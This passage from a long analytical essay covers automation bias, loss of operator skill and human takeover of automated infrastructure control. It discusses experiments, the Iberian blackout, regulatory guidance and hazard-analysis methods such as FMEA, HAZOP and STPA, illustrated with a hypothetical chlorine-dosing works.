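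A 2001 experiment with airline pilots by Sarter and Schroeder, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, gives better support to the boundary claim. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail require different responses. One version of a cockpit aid told the pilots where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both versions helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the aircraft's movement contradicted the advice. The harm was greater with the version that recommended an action. Because the pilots were professionals, inexperience can't fully explain why they followed bad advice.

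### Training with failures

Warnings didn't stop 18 of the 42 students. Another approach is to let people see the automation fail during training. Manzey's group had tried this in two earlier experiments on a similar simulated plant, with mixed results. In one, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Those who relied on diagnoses without checking them properly tended to be those who had never seen the software fail.

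In the other experiment, 75% followed the wrong diagnosis. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people. Some experienced faults for which the software raised no alarm, and the rest were only told that it could fail. Those who had experienced missed alarms monitored the alarm function more carefully and later overlooked fewer faults, but they were no better at checking diagnoses and no less likely to follow a wrong one.

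So people learned to distrust the function they had seen fail but kept trusting the other one. If this holds in real plants, a drill with a failed alarm at the chlorine works would teach operators to check the chlorine reading when no alarm sounds. It might not make them question a recommended dose, which would need a separate drill.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic. It concludes that practice alone does not overcome complacency, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that experts are prone to both. This leaves open whether training can reduce the bias, and the second life-support experiment gives some hope that it can, since failures affected the students more strongly than a run of correct diagnoses did. The percentages shouldn't be applied to a control room, because they went from 21% to 75% between two experiments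 by the same group on much the same simulation.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Students with a day or two of training may behave quite differently from professional plant operators. Jamieson and Skraaning note in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students, and they find little sign of the lumberjack effect in those four. This is a serious gap in the evidence for the effect, but hardly evidence against it. Only one of the four, an experiment with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown. In that experiment, the degree of automation made no difference before or after the breakdown.

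Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, put eight crews of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room. The crews carried out test procedures on the system that relieves excess pressure in the plant. A computer helped them through the procedures in four versions, from fully manual to highly automated. At some point a valve failed to close, and the crew had to deal with it.

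The crews handled the failure about equally well with every version. As the automation increased, their workload didn't fall, but their situation awareness improved, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. In an early account of the results, Jamieson and Skraaning reported a partial eta-squared of 0.30 for this improvement. This is a large effect, meaning that the version of the system accounted for 30% of the variation in scores not explained by other factors in the analysis.

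Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, mainly because the automation never failed. The stuck valve was part of the plant, and the computerised procedures kept working as intended. Better automation could well help a crew deal with such a fault, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the procedures themselves become unavailable or give wrong instructions.

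They also objected to how the study measured situation awareness. After each run, the operators rated which plant readings were important. But an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open at that moment, which is what helps in an emergency. The operators' self-ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop as the automation increased. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures.

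Finally, eight crews may be too few. In a simple comparison of two versions, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it averages at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. A smaller effect could easily be missed and still matter in a nuclear plant. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a null result is still informative, and they suspect that the effect is trivially small outside the laboratory.

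The objection about the valve is convincing. The study is somewhat reassuring about a common situation, in which the plant breaks and the automation keeps working, but it provides very little evidence about crews whose automation fails. But the reply doesn't strengthen the evidence for the effect. Wickens and colleagues themselves call it an open question whether the effect applies to complex real work.

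### What counts as a failure of automation

The argument about the valve depends on where the automation ends and the plant begins. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have defined automation failure sometimes too narrowly and sometimes too broadly. They propose a taxonomy with three kinds of failure that automation causes and a separate category for mistakes by people and organisations.

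| Category | What goes wrong | Example at the chlorine works |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | Part of the automation stops working | The controller loses power |
| Systemic failure | Sensors, logic and equipment work badly together | The analyser reads too high, so the controller cuts the dose |
| Interaction breakdown | The design misleads the people who use it | No screen shows that the pump is in manual |
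| Human or organisational slip | People misunderstand or mishandle the automation | A technician forgets to switch the pump back to automatic |

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show why a narrow definition of automation failure is inadequate. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) explains that software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were close to losing lift, provided the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted. It did so for 8.5 seconds at a time, repeating as long as these conditions held. In both crashes the sensor was wrong and the software followed its rules exactly, so under a narrow definition the automation could be said to have worked. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that operators care about what automation does for them, so they see any lost support or wrong behaviour as an automation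 failure.

Even under this broader definition, the nuclear study isn't a fair test, because the computerised procedures stayed correct, as far as the published exchange shows. It would have been one if the stuck valve had led the procedures to give the crew a wrong instruction, since that would have been a systemic failure.

The article drew 15 commentaries, and several again drew the boundary of automation failure differently. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) emphasizes displays that don't show pilots what the automation is doing, whether or not it is working as designed. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* proposes studying how a whole system of people and machines responds. According to *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), the taxonomy may not directly show how to prevent failures,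 but it could help testers look for hazards. That is probably its best use at a plant, where an engineer can go through the table above line by line and ask what the operator would see in each case.

Experiments have covered little of the problem. Kanaan and Donmez used the taxonomy to sort 93 automation failures from driving experiments, and only two of the studies had staged a systemic failure. None of the commentaries defended the usual practice of making the automation stop or go wrong for no apparent reason. Operators can often work out when real automation is likely to fail, but participants facing random failures can learn only how often they happen.

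The two sides disagree more about the results so far than about the right test. Wickens and colleagues would want a test in which the automation itself fails, and which measures routine performance, performance after the failure and the operator's knowledge of current readings. Jamieson and Skraaning would want qualified operators, realistic work and the kinds of failure that have occurred in industry. One experiment could meet all these conditions. Crews could run a simulated plant with either an advisory system or closed-loop control, and after some hours of normal work, a drifting sensor could make the automation act on false readings.

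The main obstacle to these experiments is the small number of crews available. People are often poor at spotting the first automation failure they meet and better at spotting the next, so each crew can be truly surprised only once. Comparing two degrees of automation might require dozens of licensed crews, and eight is already a lot for one simulator.

### AI advice to medical experts

Much recent work on AI advice comes from medicine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task after a two-week break with an AI model's estimate. Both times, they judged half of the images under time pressure.

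The AI made the experts more accurate overall. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had answered correctly without the AI changed to a wrong answer after it gave wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% is a share of cases, so it shouldn't be compared with the 43% in the life-support experiment, which is the share of people who followed a single planted error.

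A common way to measure the influence of numerical advice is the weight of advice:

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

$I$ is the person's initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final answer. If an operator at the chlorine works would have set a dose of 2.0 milligrams per litre, the software recommends 3.0 and the operator settles on 2.5, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own initial estimate did. The AI's influence was greater under time pressure. More experienced experts, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less.

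That amount of influence isn't necessarily overreliance. If the person's and the software's errors are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best weight to give the advice is

$$w^* = \frac{s_I^2}{s_I^2 + s_A^2}$$

where $s_I$ and $s_A$ are the typical sizes of the person's and the software's errors. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the software's errors are typically half as large, it is 0.8, and someone who only goes halfway is underusing good advice. What should worry a plant manager is an operator who gives the same weight to good and bad advice, or who gives it more weight simply because time is short.

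The pathology experiment is relevant to plant work because estimating a percentage resembles choosing a dose and the participants were trained in the task. Advice can reasonably be expected to shift an operator's judgement towards it too, and to shift it further when the operator is rushed. There is less reason to expect the same 7% rate, because a river, unlike a tissue image, changes during the decision, and the pathologists worked alone online, without the colleagues or the consequences they would have in a hospital. An operator who accepts a bad dose can also see the chlorine reading move and correct the mistake, which makes wrong advice less dangerous if somebody is still watching.

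### Displays that explain the automation

To keep operators from losing track of automation, designers can use displays that show what it is doing, which they call transparent. The best-known model of transparency has three levels of information: what the automation is trying to do, why it recommends an action, and what it expects to happen, including how uncertain it is.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed tests of this model, nearly all of them on military decision aids. Task performance improved in some tests, but in others it didn't improve from level to level as predicted. Effects on workload were mostly weak or absent. Trust sometimes rose convincingly. Situation awareness, which the displays were supposed to improve, rose a little in one study and not at all in another. Designers had also put the same kind of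 information at different levels in different displays, so the studies weren't all testing the same thing.

Later reviews, including those by Sargent and colleagues (2023) and van de Merwe and colleagues (2024), are more favourable and indicate that transparency can improve situation awareness and help people recover from failures. Designers still have to test each display with the people who will use it. In the life-support experiment, eleven students opened all the readings they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis, so more information on the screen might not have prevented their mistake. A display that marked the conflict between the readings and the diagnosis would have had a better chance.

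### Making room for the operator's own judgement

Another remedy is to have operators decide before they see the advice. The life-support experiment suggests this might work, since 13 of 14 students could diagnose the planted fault unaided. Most of the students who had the software's advice would presumably have reached the right answer first and then noticed that the software disagreed, even if they would otherwise have checked its advice without paying attention. But some students in the second experiment noticed a contradiction and still sided with the software, so a plant would also need a rule for settling disagreements, such as taking a further measurement.

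The pathology experiment doesn't test this remedy, because the experts made their own estimates two weeks earlier, as a baseline. The AI's advice still strongly influenced their final answers. Deciding first also takes time. It might be practical for the dose at a waterworks, where the operator usually has several minutes, but not for a collision warning that gives a pilot five seconds.

A fixed delay before the automation acts may achieve some of the same benefit. In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), which Manzey and colleagues describe, some participants had software that only recommended repairs, while others had software that carried out repairs unless they vetoed them within a set time. The second group had more automation but did better by hand after it failed, apparently because they had used the waiting time to check the diagnoses. This goes against the lumberjack effect,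 although the two groups also differed in time pressure and improved a lot with practice. If this explanation is right, the time an operator has to check may matter as much as the degree of automation.

Designers can also let the division of work change with conditions, which researchers call adaptive automation. An automated controller might hand some decisions back to the operator in quiet periods and take them over again in busy ones. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined studies from 2000 to 2025 in industrially relevant settings and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved task performance. But lower workload alone doesn't show that operators will notice a wrong instruction, and the added mode changes create more chances for mode confusion.

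## What a human operator needs in order to take over

Companies that automate a plant often answer safety concerns by pointing out that a person is still in charge and will take over if the controller fails. That argument depends on six conditions. When the failure comes, the operator must:

1. notice that something is wrong
2. understand it well enough to choose a response
3. have enough time
4. have the authority to act
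5. have the means to act, such as a manual control that works
6. still have the skill.

If each of the six conditions held in 9 failures out of 10, independently of the others, all six would hold in only about 53% of failures. Real conditions aren't independent, since a skilled operator also understands a fault sooner and so needs less time, and engineers have better ways to estimate human error. But the calculation shows how an operator who is good in every respect can still be a weak safeguard.

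Experiments on the lumberjack effect mostly concern the first two conditions. Participants sit at working controls and have permission to use them, but an operator in a real failure may lack one or both.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much of the work as they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, including handling failures that nobody foresaw. A more advanced control system may therefore depend more on its operator.

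In the vigilance experiments Bainbridge cited, people watching a display where very little happens stayed effective for no more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need alarms to alert them to problems, and she asked who would notice if the alarm system itself failed, as FirstEnergy's did 20 years later. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also can't check a fast computer's decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. It's unclear why their judgement should be good enough for this if the company installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate.

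Operators need time to understand what a process is doing before they take it over. An operator who controls the process by hand knows what it has been doing and what it will probably do next. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has only been supervising the automation has to develop that understanding during the emergency.

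Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have lost this skill.

At the chlorine works, suppose the residual has dropped to 0.5 milligrams per litre, the target is 1, and water takes ten minutes to travel from the pump to the analyser. An operator who is out of practice raises the dose by 0.5. Five minutes later the reading hasn't changed, so the operator raises the dose by another 0.5. The reading then climbs to 1 and, five minutes after that, to 1.5. A practised operator would have waited for the first increase to reach the analyser. This operator now also has to work out whether the high reading comes from the original fault or from the correction.

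The operator has to do all this when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill and less other work than usual. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills.

*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on earlier studies, with no new experiment. The word "impossible" overstates how badly plant operators monitor, because they make calls, take samples and deal with small problems all day, whereas people in vigilance experiments stare at one display waiting for a rare signal. The most useful part of the paper today is probably its account of how a remedy for one weakness can create another. If designers made the automation fail more often to keep operators alert, the operators would stop trusting it. Operators may also learn less about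 the process from a display so clear that they don't have to think about it.

She had a similar worry about written procedures, which can't cover every event. Companies train operators to follow instructions, then rely on them to improvise when no instruction applies. Hollnagel and Dekker see the same irony in their own profession. Human factors engineers use training, procedures, design and automation to control how much people's performance varies, yet few of those measures would work if people didn't adapt.

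### Skills that fade and skills that last

Researchers have tested the claim about skill most directly on airline pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, in a simulator and took away parts of the automation. All had trained to fly on basic instruments, but only two still practised this at least sometimes. None still practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

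The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. While descending to the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 8% of the time with the autopilot on and 15% of the time flying entirely by hand. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of the automation in this phase.

The pilots did much worse on the thinking tasks. Without the flight computer, 15 of the 16 could still tune a beacon and fly to it, so they hadn't forgotten how to work the equipment. But they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged by at least 2 nautical miles the point at which a pilot must abandon the approach if the runway isn't in sight. Three went below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error.

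The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then introduced faults. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. The five who didn't compare it with the other altimeters all strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading went wrong together, 15 of the 16 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off four times or more. Pilots who said they practised puzzling faults in their regular training did no better than the others, possibly because that training repeats a few familiar failures.

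Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills by following along as the automation works. But the study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Some people may also be worse at concentrating, with or without automation.

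The study tested each pilot once, so it can't show how much skill anyone had lost, or whether automation caused the loss. The co-pilot also had instructions not to point out problems, although a real colleague would. The pilots' weaker results are more relevant to infrastructure, because taking over a water works or a section of the grid requires little hand-eye skill and mostly means working out what state the plant is in and what to do next. The pilots still flew about 620 hours a year, while an operator at the chlorine works may never have dosed by hand.

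The best-known recent evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced such software in late 2021. The clinics then used the software on some days but not on others. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

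This large drop may not be due to a loss of skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took.

A loss of unaided skill alone also doesn't easily explain the results with AI. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier, though the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. Randomised trials have found that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit because the doctors working without AI had already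 lost some skill. Alternatively, a change in the patients or the pace of work may have lowered detection both with and without AI. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to forget how to spot a growth. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the software. This would worry a plant manager less than forgetting would, because an operator's attention could recover quickly once they know the automation is off.

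Other studies have not found the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, and the rate at which they found polyps unaided didn't change significantly after they had used AI. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving without AI, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered one hospital and that some of its researchers developed the software.

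Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, proposed that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, and that this is harmful only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommended regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied in the same issue, describing their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

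Even the reassuring results are little evidence about control rooms, because the doctors in Poland and in Okumura's hospital kept doing part of their work without AI and so had regular practice. Operators of closed-loop controls usually get no such practice unless somebody schedules it.

### Time available and time needed

Even a fully skilled operator can't prevent harm that occurs before they can act. For each failure, an assessor can compare the time before harm occurs with the time a person needs to notice, diagnose, travel and act. The figures below are invented but plausible.

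| Failure | Time available | Time needed | Can a person be the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump at an unstaffed site stops; reservoir holds six hours' supply | 6 hours | 3 hours: two for the call-out, one to start the spare pump | Yes |
| The same failure when demand is double | 3 hours | 3 hours | Barely |
| Chlorine overdose, operator on site | 30 minutes, while the water is in the contact tank | 20 minutes: ten for the water to reach the analyser, ten to check and stop the flow | Yes, with little to spare |
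| Chlorine overdose, technician on call | 30 minutes | More than 2 hours | No |
| Voltage collapse on a grid | Seconds | Minutes | No |

The first row assumes that the alarm works. If it doesn't, and somebody discovers the stopped pump only after four hours, the response takes seven hours in total, but the reservoir is empty after six. The two overdose rows describe the same plant with different staffing. A company that ends the night shift may remove a safeguard without changing any equipment, and it could easily miss this if it had considered only how much time a pump failure leaves to respond.

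Bainbridge recommended that a plant shut itself down automatically if shutting down is simple and cheap. If it isn't, a person can take over as long as the process can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. When a failure develops within seconds and without warning, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. When a failure develops less quickly, but still too fast for the operator to work out what is happening, operators can sometimes gain time with a response they have practised until they can do it without thinking, which requires frequent sessions on a realistic simulator. If engineers can't provide a reliable automatic response where one is needed, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the process at all.

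### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 after voltage rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, published the final report of its 49-member expert panel in March 2026. The panel attributed the blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the disconnection of generators.

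Grid voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network without delivering energy. A surplus raises the voltage. One remedy is a shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power once an operator or an automatic system connects it. Enlit's trade press article *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that investigators found substantial reactor capacity was available but not activated while the voltage was rising.

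In Spain, control-room staff connected these reactors by hand. The first large loss of generation came shortly before 12:33, and the grid collapsed about half a minute later. In that time an operator would have had to see the voltage rise, recognise that it wasn't a passing fluctuation, choose the right reactors and send the commands. The last row of the table covers this situation. More training would have made little difference, but a conventional relay could have connected a reactor once the voltage had stayed above a threshold for a second or two.

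Automatic devices disconnected generation in a fraction of a second, while equipment that could have lowered the voltage needed a human command. Enlit reports that some protection settings were sensitive enough to disconnect generators unnecessarily, for instance by tripping without delay when the voltage rose briefly. Many small solar installations also tripped.

I would be wrong to treat this as proof that automatic reactors would have saved the grid, since the panel blamed many interacting factors.

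The panel is also cautious in its recommendation. It calls for detailed analysis of such situations and a common European approach to automatic activation where appropriate. Badly coordinated switching could also do damage, because connecting too many reactors at once would pull the voltage too low. Still, the case for automating this action is strong, because the action is simple, engineers can write its rule in a sentence, and no person can perform it in time.

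People had more scope to act before the collapse. Oscillations had disturbed the grid twice in the preceding half hour, which left minutes to prepare. The panel advises grid operators to treat any sign of a weakened grid as a reason to act before the next incident. Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, insists that it "did not fail" and says that many of the recommendations are already in place or on the way.

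### Running a plant by hand

Even with enough time, the operator needs permission to act and controls to act with. Suppose the operator at the chlorine works may stop the dosing pump but needs a manager's approval to cut off the town's water. If the manager takes 15 minutes to answer the phone, the response to an overdose takes 35 minutes instead of 20, and by then the water has left the tank. A standing instruction that the operator may close the outlet first and explain afterwards costs nothing and restores the 20-minute response.

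Manual operation can work well. In November 2023, attackers broke into an industrial controller at a booster station where the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, regulates water pressure for two nearby townships. An alarm alerted the staff, who took the system offline and ran the station by hand, and officials reported no known risk to the drinking water. All six conditions held, but the station was small, its job was simple, only one site was affected, and staff could get there quickly.

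In December 2015, attackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. They could do this because the breakers still had manual controls and the companies had people who knew how to use them. A utility that had replaced its field crews with remote switching might have taken far longer.

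The number of people needed grows quickly with the number of sites. The water company described earlier ended night shifts at 12 works and sent all the alarms to one operator. If a shared fault disabled the controllers at every works, each would need someone on site around the clock. That is 36 eight-hour shifts a day, or 252 a week, which takes about 50 people working five shifts each. The company could probably run one works by hand for a month, or all 12 for a day. Its emergency plan should state which it assumes.

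Manual control is also less precise. If the operator at the chlorine works tests the water every half hour, and the river's chlorine demand can rise by 0.5 milligrams per litre between tests, the operator has to aim for a residual of 1.5 to keep it from falling below 1, and customers may notice the taste. A works that plans to run manually should decide beforehand how much extra chlorine is acceptable.

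Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or using a simulator where that isn't practical. A simple simulator can teach how the process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended also teaching general problem-solving strategies. She also noted that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the largest investment in training.

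At the chlorine works, a useful drill might have an operator dose by hand for two hours while the flow changes, with a colleague watching and the trip still active. Five operators doing this once a month would need 120 hours a year. The drill should record how long the operator took to bring the residual back to target, so that the time needed in the table is measured rather than guessed. Some drills should start with an unexplained reading, because the airline pilots did badly at finding the fault. Someone may leave the pump in manual after a drill, so switching back needs its own check.

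### What the authorities ask for

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology. It recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It also recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and operators should set the performance thresholds below which this happens.

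The European Union's binding AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires designers to ensure that people can oversee these systems effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, override its output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these systems.

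| Condition | CISA and partners | EU AI Act | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Monitor outputs and detect anomalies | Overseers can detect anomalies | Who notices when the monitoring fails |
| Understand | Ask for explanations; check other sensors | Overseers can interpret the output | Whether explanations of AI are good enough for plant work |
| Time | Add points where a person can intervene | Oversight suited to the risk and the system's autonomy | Whether the person can act before harm occurs |
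| Authority | Define roles and procedures | Overseers have authority | Whether they may also stop the service |
| Means | Fall back to conventional automation or manual operation | A way to stop the system safely | Who runs the plant after the stop, and for how long |
| Skill | Maintain manual skills | Training and competence for oversight | How often to practise, and how to test it |

Both documents cover authority and means reasonably well but are weakest on time. Neither sets out a comparison like the one above, so a company could give a person every power the Act requires and still expect them to stop a failure that takes three seconds. The advice to keep a person in the loop concerns AI, so it doesn't have to conflict with the lesson from Spain. A conventional relay can act quickly by a fixed rule, while a learned model advises engineers on the relay's threshold.

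Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. If this only means warning them, it offers little protection, as the life-support experiment showed.

The Act also doesn't cover systems that follow only rules written by people, which include nearly all the relays and controllers that run infrastructure today. Even a learned component may fall outside the high-risk category, because the Act's preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it but aren't necessary for it to function. A learned alarm for high chlorine seems to fit that description, but a learned controller that sets the dose all day arguably doesn't, although it could do more harm. Regulators or courts may have to settle the question.

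An operator who takes over must also run the process after stopping the automated system. If a learned model set the dose at the chlorine works, an operator who stopped it would still have to disinfect the water. Switching to the old PID controller would be much easier for that operator than adjusting the pump by hand. But if nobody has used the controller for three years, it may still be tuned for a pump that the works has since replaced, so the works would need to test the controller as regularly as it drills its staff.

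## Finding the ways automated control can fail

A waterworks can only prepare its operators for failures that somebody has thought of. Safety engineers look for possible failures through hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. They do this before estimating probabilities, because a failure nobody has identified won't be included in the estimates. The main methods start the search in different places, which affects how well they reveal reliance on automation and on the people expected to catch its mistakes.

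### Part by part and flow by flow

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts. An analyst lists the components, writes down each way a component could fail, and works out the effect on the whole plant. One row for the chlorine-dosing plant might look like this:

| Part | How it fails | Effect on the plant | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine analyser | Reads half the true value | Controller overdoses the water | High-chlorine alarm, then the operator |

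A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts with the process. A team takes one pipe or vessel at a time, states what should happen there, and applies guide words such as "none", "more", "less" and "reverse". "More" applied to the chlorine flow gives an overdose:

| Flow | Guide word | Possible causes | Consequence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine into the water | More | Analyser reads low; pump left in manual after demand falls | Overdosed water reaches the town | High-chlorine alarm and operator; trip |

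Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) spread through the chemical industry after an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974. The water industry later adopted the method, mostly to look for contamination. UK Ministry of Defence guidance calls for a study team from several disciplines with substantial experience of the system.

Both rows contain the same mistake, although they look reasonable. If the analyser reads half the true value, the controller raises the dose until the reading is back at its target of 1 milligram per litre. The true residual is then 2 milligrams per litre. The alarm uses the same reading, so it doesn't sound, and the operator has nothing to respond to. If the trip also uses that analyser, it won't act either.

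A careful team would catch this, but both forms have a column for whatever is supposed to limit the damage, and it is easy to write "operator responds to alarm" there. The team should ask which instrument would alert the operator and whether that instrument is the one that has failed. Otherwise the analysis relies on the operator without checking that the alarm would work.

### Harm without a failure

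A system can cause harm even when every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Its software prevented the pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, a sensible precaution. But the aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels didn't activate, so the reversers stayed locked on the ground. The pilots expected the reversers to work as usual and quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner, which pushed the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

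No part had broken, so an FMEA would have had no failure to start from. The pilots also had good evidence for relying on the reversers, which had worked on every ordinary landing.

Something similar could happen at the chlorine works. Suppose the analyser holds its last reading while a technician cleans it, so that the controller doesn't react to a false zero. Rain then raises the river's chlorine demand from 1 to 1.5. The controller still receives a reading of 1 and leaves the dose at 2. The residual falls to 0.5, but the low-chlorine alarm doesn't sound. A HAZOP team could find this under "less chlorine", but only if somebody on the team knew that the analyser holds its reading during cleaning.

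### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson and Thomas's handbook describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method designed for such cases. STPA treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, whether or not a part has failed.

The first step is to define the losses that people want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, and that engineers want the system never to be in. A full chlorine tank is a hazard in the ordinary sense but doesn't count here, because the works can't operate without one. For the chlorine works, the list could be short:

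- Loss 1: people become ill or are injured
- Loss 2: the town has no water
- Hazard 1: water leaves the works with too little chlorine (loss 1)
- Hazard 2: water leaves the works with too much chlorine (loss 1)
- Hazard 3: the works sends out no water (loss 2)

None of the hazards mentions a component, because a hazard called "analyser failure" would limit the search to one cause from the start. Restating each hazard as something that must not happen gives a safety constraint, such as "water must not leave the works with too much chlorine".

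The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands go down the diagram and feedback comes back up. The method treats human controllers the same way as equipment.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Change the set point; switch the pump to manual; close the outlet | Residual and alarms, from the analyser; current dose |
| Dosing controller | Change the pump's speed | Residual, from the analyser; flow, from the flow meter |
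| Trip | Cut power to the pump | Residual, from the same analyser or a second one |

Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the control structure can be enough to expose a flaw. Here it shows that the operator supervises the controller, but both rely on the same analyser for information about the water. The diagram can also include the managers who decide whether anyone is on site at night. Their feedback might be a monthly report showing no incidents, which would look the same whether the night shift was unnecessary or was preventing incidents.

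The third step is to find unsafe control actions. There are four kinds, and the analyst considers each of them for every command.

| Kind | Controller sets the dose | Operator closes the outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Doesn't dose while water is flowing (hazard 1) | Leaves the outlet open when the tank holds overdosed water (hazard 2) |
| Given when it is unsafe | Raises the dose when the true residual is already on target (hazard 2) | Closes the outlet when the water is fine (hazard 3) |
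| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Raises the dose long after demand has risen (hazard 1) | Closes it more than 30 minutes after an overdose starts, when the water has begun to leave the tank (hazard 2) |
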